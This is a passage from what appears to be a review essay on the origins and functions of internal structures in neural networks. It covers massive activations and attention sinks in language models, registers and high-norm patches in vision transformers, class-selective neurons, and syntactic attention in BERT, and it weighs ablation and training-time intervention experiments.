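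Removing massive activations from LLaMA3 8B eliminates its sinks, but the sandwich-norm model has sinks with much smaller values. These results are compatible. The ablation shows that the sinks in LLaMA3 8B depend on massive activations, while the retraining shows that a model can form sinks without them, because it could learn another way to set the first token apart.

The ablation also has a confound that *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen and Yao, 2026) points out in experiments of this kind. Deleting a block's output changes both the length and the direction of the token's vector. Only the direction matters after normalisation, so the sinks may vanish because the BOS vector's direction has changed. An experimenter could separate the two effects by dividing the whole BOS vector by ten just after the massive activations form. The next block would then receive the same normalised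 input as before.

Such an experiment would also test a possible benefit of the BOS vector's great length. Each block adds its output to the stream, and the longer a vector is, the less a given addition changes its direction. If later blocks add a perpendicular vector of length 30, a BOS vector of length 3,000 turns by about half a degree, while one of length 30 turns by 45 degrees. Great length could therefore keep the sink's key constant over many layers. If the sinks persisted at first and then faded in deeper layers, keeping the key constant would be a good explanation of what the length is for.

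### Compression in the middle layers

The same ablation also eliminated compression, in which a few directions account for nearly all the variation in the tokens' vectors in the middle layers of language models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure compression with an entropy that is low when one direction dominates. In LLaMA3 8B, this entropy normally drops to 0.02, but it stayed near 0.5 after the ablation.

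They also prove that massive activations must have this effect. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors $x_i$. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and the BOS vector, the total squared length along the BOS direction is

$$M + \sum_{i} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i = M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The dominant direction captures at least as much as any other, so its share of the total is at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$. Take 1,000 ordinary tokens with vectors of length 1 and a BOS vector of length 1,000. $M$ is then a million and $R$ is 1,000, which gives the dominant direction at least 99.9% of the total, even if the ordinary vectors point in every possible direction.

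The proof is correct, but it makes compression look less important. One long vector is enough to lower the entropy, and the other tokens may have lost no information. Normalisation works on each token separately, so the length of the BOS vector doesn't change the input that blocks receive at other tokens. Compression in this sense is an unavoidable by-product of massive activations.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of their layers, compress it with little mixing until about 85% of the way through, and refine their predictions in the rest. Across six models, changes in the length of the BOS vector correlated with changes in entropy at −0.9 and with changes in the sink rate at 0.58. The correlation with entropy is close to what the proof guarantees, so it adds little support for a separate compression stage. A better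 test would measure the entropy of the tokens other than BOS.

### Weight decay and the size of the values over training

Massive activations form early in training. In Pythia 410M and 6.9B, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, together with attention sinks and compression, and all three persisted to the end. The massive activations may grow rapidly at first and then slowly shrink.

Weight decay could cause the decline. A SwiGLU block multiplies together the effects of three weight matrices, so if the relevant weights in each shrink by 20%, the output falls by almost half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). This shrinkage would barely raise the loss, because normalisation produces nearly the same vector whether the largest value is 2,000 or 4,000. The runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues fit this explanation. Without weight decay, the largest activation was more than three times the usual size, with no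 gain in perplexity. It was half the usual size when the model was trained on twice as much text.

But these are separate runs, and the longer one must also have lowered its learning rate more slowly. A more convincing test would track the largest activation through a single run, with weight decay switched off partway. If the account is right, much of the size is left over from early training and has no function, even in a model that still needs the values to be large.

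### A response to concentrated gradients?

Chen and Yao propose that massive activations protect training from a side effect of sinks. When later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients flow back to it. For one head, the gradient for the first token's value vector $v_1$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_1} = \sum_t a_{t1}\, g_t$$

where $a_{t1}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to the first token and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. If 1,000 tokens each give the first token half of their attention, any component their gradients have in common arrives 500 times over. Chen and Yao call this a gradient sink. In their models, which have about 100 million and 300 million parameters, the gradients for keys and especially values were far larger at the first token than elsewhere.

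During backpropagation, RMSNorm shrinks gradients roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the vector it normalised. If the first token's vector is 100 times longer, the gradients passed back through it are therefore about 100 times smaller. On this view, massive activations keep gradients from becoming too large.

To test it, Chen and Yao reduced the supposed threat. Their modification, V-scale, multiplies each value vector $v$ by

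$$\phi = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}$$

which leaves long value vectors almost unchanged and shrinks short ones, such as those at sinks. The gradients for short value vectors shrink too. Models trained with V-scale kept their sinks, but the first token's vector was clearly shorter, and validation loss was slightly lower. Nesse would recognise this as a test of cues, since the response weakened when the threat did.

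The result has another possible explanation, because V-scale also changes the forward computation. A sink works best when its value vector is close to zero, and V-scale helps shrink that vector. If massive activations normally help keep the vector small, a V-scale model would need them less, regardless of what happens to the gradients. Testing a version that shrinks the gradients without changing the forward computation would distinguish between the two explanations.

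It is also unclear why training would build such a defence, since gradient descent lowers the loss and smaller gradients at one token do not do that by themselves. But the vector could lengthen automatically. The output of normalisation does not depend on the vector's length, so the gradient that passes back through it is at right angles to the vector. A step at right angles always makes a vector longer: a vector of length 3 that moves 4 units at right angles ends up with length 5. Large gradients would then lengthen the first token's vector until normalisation weakened them. This is only a sketch, because training adjusts the weights and not the vectors themselves. If it is right, massive activations would be a by-product of large gradients, and would limit those gradients only incidentally. Chen and Yao acknowledge that they have not fully explained how training produces massive activations.

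Their account also has to explain why the sandwich-norm model trained well with much smaller activations while keeping nearly all its sinks. The extra normalisation might control the gradients in another way, but nobody has reported measuring this.

### Weakening the effect and removing it completely

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue that massive activations are useful but too rigid, because they give attention the same first-token vector whatever the text. Their method, WeMask, sets some coordinates of that vector to zero before it enters attention, in every layer after the massive activations appear. It chooses the coordinates to which RMSNorm's learned scale gives the most weight. They applied it to Qwen3-4B and averaged the scores on five question-answering tests:

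| Share of coordinates set to zero | Applied only after fine-tuning | Applied during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

The gains from partial masking are at most half a point, so they are weak evidence that massive activations hurt performance. WeMask also doesn't target the massive activations themselves, so it is misleading to describe the partial masks as removing 10% or 70% of the effect. When Shi and colleagues instead masked the coordinates with the largest activations, performance dropped substantially.

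A full mask removes the first token's entire vector from the input to attention, including anything useful besides the massive activations. Applied after fine-tuning, it lowered scores on several tests to the level of guessing, but it did not hurt performance on every test. A version of the model fine-tuned for mathematics scored 20.9% with the full mask and 20.3% without it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, a version fine-tuned for safety scored 79.8 with the mask and 66.2 without it. The claim that complete removal always hurts therefore seems too strong, though it is hard to see why the same mask would severely damage some abilities and leave others intact.

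The full mask lowered the score by 26.5 points when it was applied without fine-tuning, but by only 2.2 points when it was present during fine-tuning. Most of the drop therefore came from removing the vector without giving the model a chance to adapt. The remaining 2.2 points could reflect a real loss, or fine-tuning may have been too short to replace something the model had relied on throughout its original training.

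## High-norm background patches in vision transformers

Extreme values also form in transformers that process images, where they can overwrite information about part of the image. A vision transformer might cut an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which serve as its tokens. The model turns the 588 colour values of each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds a CLS token, which corresponds to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. Every token can attend to every other, unlike in models that generate text.

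Researchers often plot how much attention the CLS token gives each patch in the last layer. In a good map the main object stands out, and some programs use a model's attention features to find objects without labelled examples. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels, did surprisingly badly at finding objects this way, although its predecessor DINO had done well. DINOv2's maps had bright spots in the sky and other plain areas.

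The vectors at these patches had a very large norm, or length. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches had a norm below 100. Darcet's group set a threshold of 150, and 2.37% of patches exceeded it, or about six in an image of 256 patches. The high norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes had them, starting with ViT-Large at about 300 million parameters. They occurred mostly in patches that looked almost identical to their neighbours.

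### What the patches contain

To find out what these vectors contain, Darcet's group trained linear probes, simple models that each predict one kind of information from a single vector.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| The patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
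| The type of aircraft in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| The ImageNet class of the image (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

High-norm patches contain less information about their own part of the image than ordinary patches do, and more about the whole image. They gave better classification results than ordinary patches on all 14 datasets, though only narrowly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models reuse redundant patches to store and process information about the whole image. They considered this a problem only because it happened inside the image, where it erased local detail.

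*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) replicated the probes on the same model and found a larger gap on ImageNet, 68.3% against 50.0%. It also found high-norm patches in several models with fewer than 300 million parameters, so size is not the only cause. The pattern did not hold in PVT, a design that lowers the image's resolution in stages. PVT's high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classification, and a probe predicted their position with 100% accuracy, which would be easy if they always appeared in the same place. Some vision transformers seem to lack extreme values at isolated patches. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in CLIP and DINOv2 but not in MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

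### Registers

Darcet's group added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input. Each register starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image, and the model discards its output at the end. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. In models trained this way, the high-norm patches disappeared, and in DINOv2 the high norms moved to the registers. The information also moved to the registers. A probe on the register of a one-register model identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in a comparable model without registers.

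In the table, the score before each arrow is for a model trained without registers, and the score after it is for a model trained with four. Segmentation means labelling every pixel, and its score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. The object discovery score is the share of images in which a program called LOST drew a box that matched an object.

| Model | Classification (ImageNet) | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
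|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III, trained on labels | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on captions | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

Registers barely affected classification, but they greatly improved object discovery in two of the three models. OpenCLIP did not improve, probably because LOST, the object discovery method, used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which showed no trace of the high-norm patches even without registers. DINOv2 with registers still scored lower on object discovery than the original DINO, which scored 61.9.

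One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from DINOv2's maps. ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers, so they may also help in some way unrelated to the artefacts.

### Moving the high norms without retraining

Two separately trained models can also differ in ways other than the one being studied. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided this problem by moving the high norms within a single trained model. In a version of OpenCLIP, they traced the high norms to the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons, which they call "register neurons", were consistently very active at the affected patches.

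To find them automatically, they averaged each neuron's activation at high-norm patches over many images and picked the neurons with the highest averages. They then added one blank token to the input, with a starting vector of zeros, and edited each register neuron $n$ while the model ran:

$$a_n(\text{new token}) \leftarrow \max_p a_n(p), \qquad a_n(p) \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ for every other token } p$$

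The edit gives the new token each register neuron's highest activation and sets that neuron's activation to zero at all other tokens. The high norms then formed at the new token, and the patches stayed normal. The same edit could also move the high norms to any chosen patch. Editing randomly chosen neurons did not work, even with activations copied from the register neurons, so the effect depends on the directions the register neurons write to in the residual stream.

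In DINOv2-Large, the edit raised object discovery on VOC 2007 from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. Segmentation rose from 48.2 to 49.1, matching the model trained with registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. The edit didn't change the weights, so the improvement in object discovery is strong evidence that the location of the high norms caused the poor original score.

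In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used this harm to defend CLIP against attacks that fool it with a wrong label written on an object. These attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time on a set of about 1,000 images. When the researchers moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%. Covering the writing with a plain colour had almost the same effect (7.6%), as one would expect if a high norm wipes out what a patch contains.

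### Does the model need what the patches store?

When Jiang and colleagues deleted the high norms by setting OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero everywhere, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. When they moved the high norms to an extra token instead, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. These results are consistent with the storage being useful and only its location being harmful, but they don't prove it. A probe can show that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it. Zeroing also removes a constant along with any information about the image, so losing the constant could explain the drop in accuracy.

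Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) concluded in *SINDER* that the high-norm patches contain essentially no information about the image. In the largest DINOv2 model, these patches had an average norm of 434, compared with 57.6 for normal ones, and pointed in nearly the same direction in every image, with an average angle of only 5.5 degrees between images. The researchers could predict this direction from the model's weights alone.

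That conclusion doesn't follow from the angles. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart still differ by a vector of length 42, which is almost as long as a normal patch's vector. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) makes a similar point about registers. A few extreme coordinates make the vectors look identical across images, but normalisation scales these coordinates down before attention, so the model can still use differences in the other coordinates.

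Researchers have tested whether the model needs those differences by replacing the stored content with something plausible. Sun, Chen and colleagues set all registers to their average values in every layer. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) compared zeros, averages and register values from other images as replacements. Jiang and colleagues removed OpenCLIP's high norms completely and instead gave each attention head a constant key and value, averaged over 1,000 images. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent.

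| Model | Intact | Zeros | Averages | Values from other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, no trained registers | 71.3 | 55.6 | 71.3 | – |
| DINOv2 small, with registers | 67.3 | 48.4 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| DINOv3 small, with registers | 62.0 | 25.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| DINOv3 base, with registers | 73.3 | 36.8 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| DINOv2 giant, with registers | 87.0 | – | 87.0 | – |

Only zeroing does real damage. This was also true for segmentation, where zeroing the registers in the small DINOv3 model lowered the score from 78.5 to 47.6, while the replacements left it at 78.6. As a control, Parodi and colleagues replaced the CLS token with its average, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, or chance level. The method can therefore detect content that a model needs.

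These models depend on having a token with suitable keys and values, much as language models depend on attention sinks, but they depend very little on what that token contains about the particular image. The original claim that the location is harmful still holds up well, but "storage" is probably the wrong name for the token's useful function. The image information could be a by-product, because a token that has lost its own content and attends to the whole picture will pick up a summary of it even if no later layer needs one.

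There is some evidence against this. Lappe and Giese found that in the largest DINOv2 model with registers, most of what the CLS token collects in the last layer comes from the registers, and that it differs between images. Yet averaging the registers in a model of that size left its accuracy at 87.0%. The most likely explanation is that the same information is also available elsewhere, such as in the CLS token's own residual stream. Consistent with this, when Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the registers in addition to the CLS token and the average patch, accuracy did not improve in the small and base models and rose by only 0.1 points in the large one.

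Parodi's group tested only small and base models, sizes at which DINOv2 forms no high-norm patches even without registers. The test on the giant model covered only classification, so segmentation in a giant model might still depend on the content of its registers.

### Deletion with a chance to adapt

Removing the high norms can also work if the model can adjust. Wang's group fine-tuned the largest DINOv2 model on 30,000 images, which took about six hours on a single GPU. The training pulled each high-norm patch towards a weighted average of its neighbours and changed only the singular values of the weight matrices. The repaired model classified images as well as before. On Potsdam-3, a test of segmenting aerial images without labels, its score rose from 67.0 to 70.3, while the model with registers scored 61.0. Fine-tuning may have moved the useful constant to another token, such as CLS.

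*DINOv3* (2025) reports the nearest thing to a retraining ablation at large scale. Its developers trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model for 150,000 steps each:

| Change to the model | Classification (ImageNet) | Segmentation (ADE20k) | High-norm patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 53.2 | Yes |
| Four registers | 86.6 | 53.0 | None |
| Learned key and value in each head | 86.5 | 52.7 | Some remain |
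| Learned constant added to the attention output | 86.3 | 52.2 | No clear outliers, but higher norms overall |

The developers chose registers, which gave the cleanest maps and the best classification. But the differences in scores were small, and the unmodified model scored best on segmentation. So the high-norm patches did little measurable harm on these two tests, at least early in training (the full run lasted a million steps). The clearest evidence of harm still comes from object discovery, which this comparison did not include.

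### What registers leave unsolved

An attention map can be misleading even when it looks clean. Lappe and Giese show an image for which the CLS token's attention to the patches looks sensible, but the patches' contribution is unrelated to the layer's total attention output (cosine similarity −0.009). Most of that output came from the registers, which the map leaves out. This problem appeared in the larger models but not the small ones.

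Registers also don't make the model's summary of an image correspond to the main object. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch most similar to the CLS output lies inside a box around the object. It did so 42.7% of the time for an ordinary vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers and 68.4% for a convolutional network. High norms can't be the main cause of the transformers' low scores. The scores were low from the start of training, whereas DINOv2's high norms appeared only after a third of its training. The original DINO also scored only 45.3%, although it has no high-norm patches.

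They blame what they call "lazy aggregation". Labels for whole images don't indicate where the object is, and attention lets the many background patches absorb information about it. When they limited attention to small windows in every layer of a small model, the score rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. The drop may mean that spreading information across the background helps classification, but narrow windows also prevent many other useful exchanges between patches.

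### Registers in newer models

Registers have become a common component. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated general design, includes four by default. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes high-norm tokens during training on industrial-scale data and reports that registers improved accuracy by 0.8% on a video test and 0.3% on images.

Registers don't remove every kind of extreme value. DINOv3 also developed outlier dimensions. Removing them from the finished model made little difference, but penalising them during training lowered performance, which is the opposite of how BERT's outlier dimensions behaved. They may be useful only while the model is learning, or the penalty may have done harm in some other way.

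Some newer systems keep the registers' output instead of discarding it. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses registers to exchange information between several input images, and the registers also proved useful for later tasks. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a network to reconstruct images from DINOv2's output. Adding the registers to the full set of patches reduced FID, a standard measure of reconstruction error, from 0.52 to 0.47. When they took the registers from a recoloured copy of an image and left the patches unchanged, the reconstruction's average colour shifted towards that of the copy. The registers therefore contain details about individual images that a second network can use, even though DINOv2 classifies just as well without them.

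## Class-selective neurons: useful early in training, dispensable later

DINOv3's outlier dimensions may be useful only while the model is learning. Researchers have tested this idea more thoroughly on class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to images of one class, such as cats. They can suppress many of these neurons after the first stage of training with little effect on accuracy, even though the neurons are common in image classifiers and look clearly useful.

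### The class selectivity index

Most of this work uses convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies one small filter at every position in an image. Researchers average the neuron's activation over all positions, then over all images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean for all the other classes, the class selectivity index is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

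A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

A neuron with a low index can still be informative. Suppose there are ten classes, and a neuron is fully active for five and silent for the other five. Its index is only 0.38, but it halves the number of possible classes for every image. A neuron with an index of 1 identifies one class, but on nine images out of ten it only rules that class out.

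### What happens when selective neurons are deleted

A neuron that responds to cats seems to explain how a network recognises cats. Similar discoveries in language models encouraged this view, especially the "sentiment neuron" that Alec Radford and colleagues reported in 2017. If networks rely mostly on selective neurons, deleting those neurons should reduce performance the most.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Ari Morcos and three colleagues zeroed neurons one at a time to test whether deleting class-selective neurons does more damage. In a simple network for recognising handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most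 of that negative correlation. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, deleting selective neurons did no more damage than deleting others.

Deleting neurons one at a time can fail to reveal their function, though. If five neurons all detect cats, the network may not need any particular one of them. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed the single-neuron results but found signs that selectivity was useful when they deleted neurons in groups. It also cites Bolei Zhou and colleagues, who found that deleting a selective neuron lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, so overall accuracy could stay the same.

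Results from other kinds of network are mixed. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that zeroing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz made an audio model worse at classifying musical genres, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. This is good evidence that the model depends on those neurons, but it doesn't show that an audio model has to develop them.

### Training networks to be less selective

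To find out whether networks need selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos added it to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the average index over all layers except the output layer, which must be selective because each output stands for one class. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it.

They first tried this on ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, using Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With $\alpha = -1$, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. With $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity 2.5-fold without losing accuracy, and about 20-fold while losing about two percentage points.

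Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at $\alpha = 5$ ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. So selectivity fails both the blocking and augmenting tests for a useful trait, at least for accuracy on ordinary images.

The penalty could have just spread the same class information across several neurons, so that a combination of neurons was as selective as a single neuron had been before. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective linear combination of neurons. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. The penalty therefore removed much of the selectivity rather than just spreading it across neurons.

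The gain in ResNet18 is weaker evidence that selectivity does harm, because a penalty on any property can improve accuracy by limiting how closely a network fits its training images. The ResNet20 results are enough to show that a network can do without much of its usual selectivity.

### A trade-off in robustness

Accuracy on ordinary images can miss a benefit that appears only when images are altered. In a second paper, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested the same kind of networks on two sorts of altered images. The first had natural damage, such as noise and blur. Penalising selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on these images from 13.5% to 17% and helped with all 15 kinds of damage.

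The second sort came from attacks that compute small changes to an image to mislead a particular network, and the less selective networks did worse on these. Nesse would call this a trade-off, since lowering selectivity protects against one danger but makes the network more vulnerable to another.

If we are studying how a network resists attacks, then resisting them is a function of selectivity in Cummins's sense. But this function can't explain why selectivity develops, because ordinary training images contain no attacks.

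### The early rise and fall of selectivity

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the training process to find out why networks develop selectivity if they need so little of it. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through all the training images. The network has four main groups of layers, called modules and numbered 4 to 7.

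Selectivity had risen sharply in every module after about a fifth of the first epoch's images. In modules 4 to 6 it then fell rapidly over the next few epochs, settling at about 0.4 in module 6 and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. In module 7, the last before the output, it stayed at around 0.7.

Ranadive's group then deleted neurons from copies of the network saved at different epochs. Within each module, they zeroed more and more neurons, starting with the most selective, and repeated this with the neurons in random order as a control. They scaled accuracy so they could compare a poor early network with a good late one.

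In modules 4 and 6, deleting selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the damage from random deletion hardly changed. The pattern was less clear in module 5. In module 7, selective neurons were more important than random ones throughout training, as expected for a module so close to the output.

This supports the idea that selective neurons in the earlier modules lose importance. But in modules 4 to 6, random deletion did more damage than selective deletion at every epoch, including the first few. The selective neurons were more useful early than late, but nothing in these experiments suggests they were ever more useful than the rest.

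Ranadive and colleagues speculate that class selectivity early in training is a crude shortcut. ResNets have connections that carry a layer's output past later layers, much like the residual stream, so early layers could learn rough class detectors and pass their results almost directly to the output. In line with this, representations in early and late modules were very similar in the first few epochs and much less so afterwards. The similarity doesn't prove that the later layers relied on the early detectors.

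### Starting the penalty at different times

The most informative experiment used the penalty from Leavitt and Morcos at a strength of $\alpha = -20$. Ranadive's group applied it only to modules 4 to 6 and varied when it started and ended:

| When the penalty applied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, without a break | Much lower, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| From the start, for four epochs only | Recovered by epoch 20 |
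| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Close to that of an ordinary network |

The same penalty was therefore harmful when applied from the start of training but nearly harmless when the network had first completed one epoch without it. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the penalty began at the start than when it began at epoch 5. An experimenter who suppressed selectivity only in a well-trained network would have missed this difference.

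Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training. The second row of the table suggests this is too strong. A network that spent its first four epochs under the penalty missed the early peak in selectivity but caught up once the penalty ended. It may have needed some selectivity later to catch up.

Another possible explanation for the harm is that a penalty this strong disrupts any untrained network, because the easiest way to make neurons less selective at that stage may be to stop them from carrying class information at all. A network that has already learned useful features could lower its selectivity without losing as much. The results with weaker penalties fit either explanation, since $\alpha = -1$ from the start made little difference and stronger ones did increasing harm. A useful control would be to apply an equally disruptive penalty, unrelated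 to selectivity, over the same periods.

Rewarding selectivity early did not help either. Training with $\alpha = 1$ or $5$ for only the first epoch or the first four lowered accuracy. As with super weights in language models, the amount of selectivity that develops on its own seems to suit the rest of the network.

The selectivity that remains in modules 4 to 6 may be a vestige, as Ranadive and colleagues describe it, but some of it could be a by-product of useful features. A neuron that detects fur, for example, will respond more to some classes than to others even if no later layer uses it to identify a class. The average selectivity index can't distinguish a vestige from a by-product. Tracking individual neurons would show whether those that are selective at the end of training are the same ones that were selective in the first epoch. If they are mostly different neurons, the remaining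 selectivity shouldn't be called a vestige.

### Saphra's argument from training history

Selective neurons are one of Saphra's main examples of how a finished network can mislead researchers. In the essay in The Gradient, Saphra warns that deletion puts a network in an unfamiliar state, and adds that structures can depend on one another or compete, as an animal with a keen sense of smell may come to rely less on sight. These relationships may not be visible at the end of training.

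Saphra was also nearly misled by finished models. Colleagues had found that text classifiers trained from different random starting points fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar text differently. Training seemed to have trapped them in separate solutions, but one cluster might have contained slower learners that would later join the other. Copies saved earlier in training settled the question by showing that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others moved to the better cluster.

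In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra went further, saying that a network performs better if you prevent selective neurons from developing. That is true of ResNet18 under a moderate penalty, but not in general. ResNet20 did not improve, and ResNet-50 got much worse under a strong penalty applied from the start of training.

Saphra grants in the essay that causal claims require interventions as well as watching a network train, just as biologists have to expose bacteria to antibiotics to study resistance. Saphra also accepts that a finished network can be used to answer simple questions, such as what a neuron responds to. The essay's broader complaint still applies to much current research. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, which Saphra co-wrote, that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point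 in its training.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

Saphra also took part in an experiment that intervened during training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads in BERT that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This pattern, which they call syntactic attention structure, appears abruptly around step 20,000 of training, while the loss is falling steeply. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at grammar tests, such as preferring "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself".

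The order of events suggests that the attention pattern helps with grammar, but the pattern could also be a side effect of learning. Across 25 finished BERT models trained from different random starting points, those with a stronger pattern were no better at grammar or at predicting words, so this comparison gave no evidence that the pattern has a function.

Chen's group therefore added a loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three runs. Lower loss and higher grammar scores are better.

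| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training clearly raised the loss. The damage to grammar is less certain, because the 13-point gap at step 300,000 has a standard error of about 7 points. Grammar showed no sign of catching up by that step, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes suppression as delaying the ability that normally follows.

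The 25 ordinary models showed no correlation, probably because all of them had developed enough of the pattern that a little more made no difference. In the models that Chen's group rewarded for the pattern, grammar improved before the pattern reached full strength, which fits this explanation.

Brief suppression slightly lowered the loss at step 100,000, but the advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. Chen and colleagues chose suppression for 3,000 steps because it gave the best loss at step 100,000, which may have exaggerated the gain. They think brief suppression gives the model time to learn from more distant words before it starts to rely on grammatical neighbours.

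When suppression ended mattered more than how long it lasted. With the pattern suppressed, BERT began to learn another strategy around step 6,000. Models did worst on every measure if suppression ended during this switch. If it ended earlier, the attention pattern could still form. If it ended later, the pattern did not recover properly, but the damage to performance was limited.

BERT could train without the attention pattern for the first few thousand steps, but did worse when the pattern was suppressed throughout training. In ResNet-50, penalizing selectivity was harmless after the first epoch. But Chen's group varied only when suppression ended. Testing whether a mature BERT still needs the pattern would require starting the penalty after step 30,000, as Ranadive's group started theirs at epoch 5.

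The penalty may also have affected more than syntax. It discouraged any head from attending strongly to a grammatically related word, whatever the reason for that attention, and such words are often close together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related structure could be the true cause.

### Parts whose role changes during training

Several recent studies have found that different parts of a language model do the same job at different stages of training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that some attention heads that help models use context to interpret ambiguous nouns matter early in training, then lose influence to others. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B are at first almost entirely responsible for making verbs agree with their subjects. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 has become the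 most important. None of the models in that study had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) proposes that early structures also help later ones to form. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features, at seven points in training. In Pythia-160M, 64% of the features active at the end belonged to a hierarchy that had grown from early ones. This is evidence about the order in which features appear. Removing the early features during training would test whether the later ones need them.

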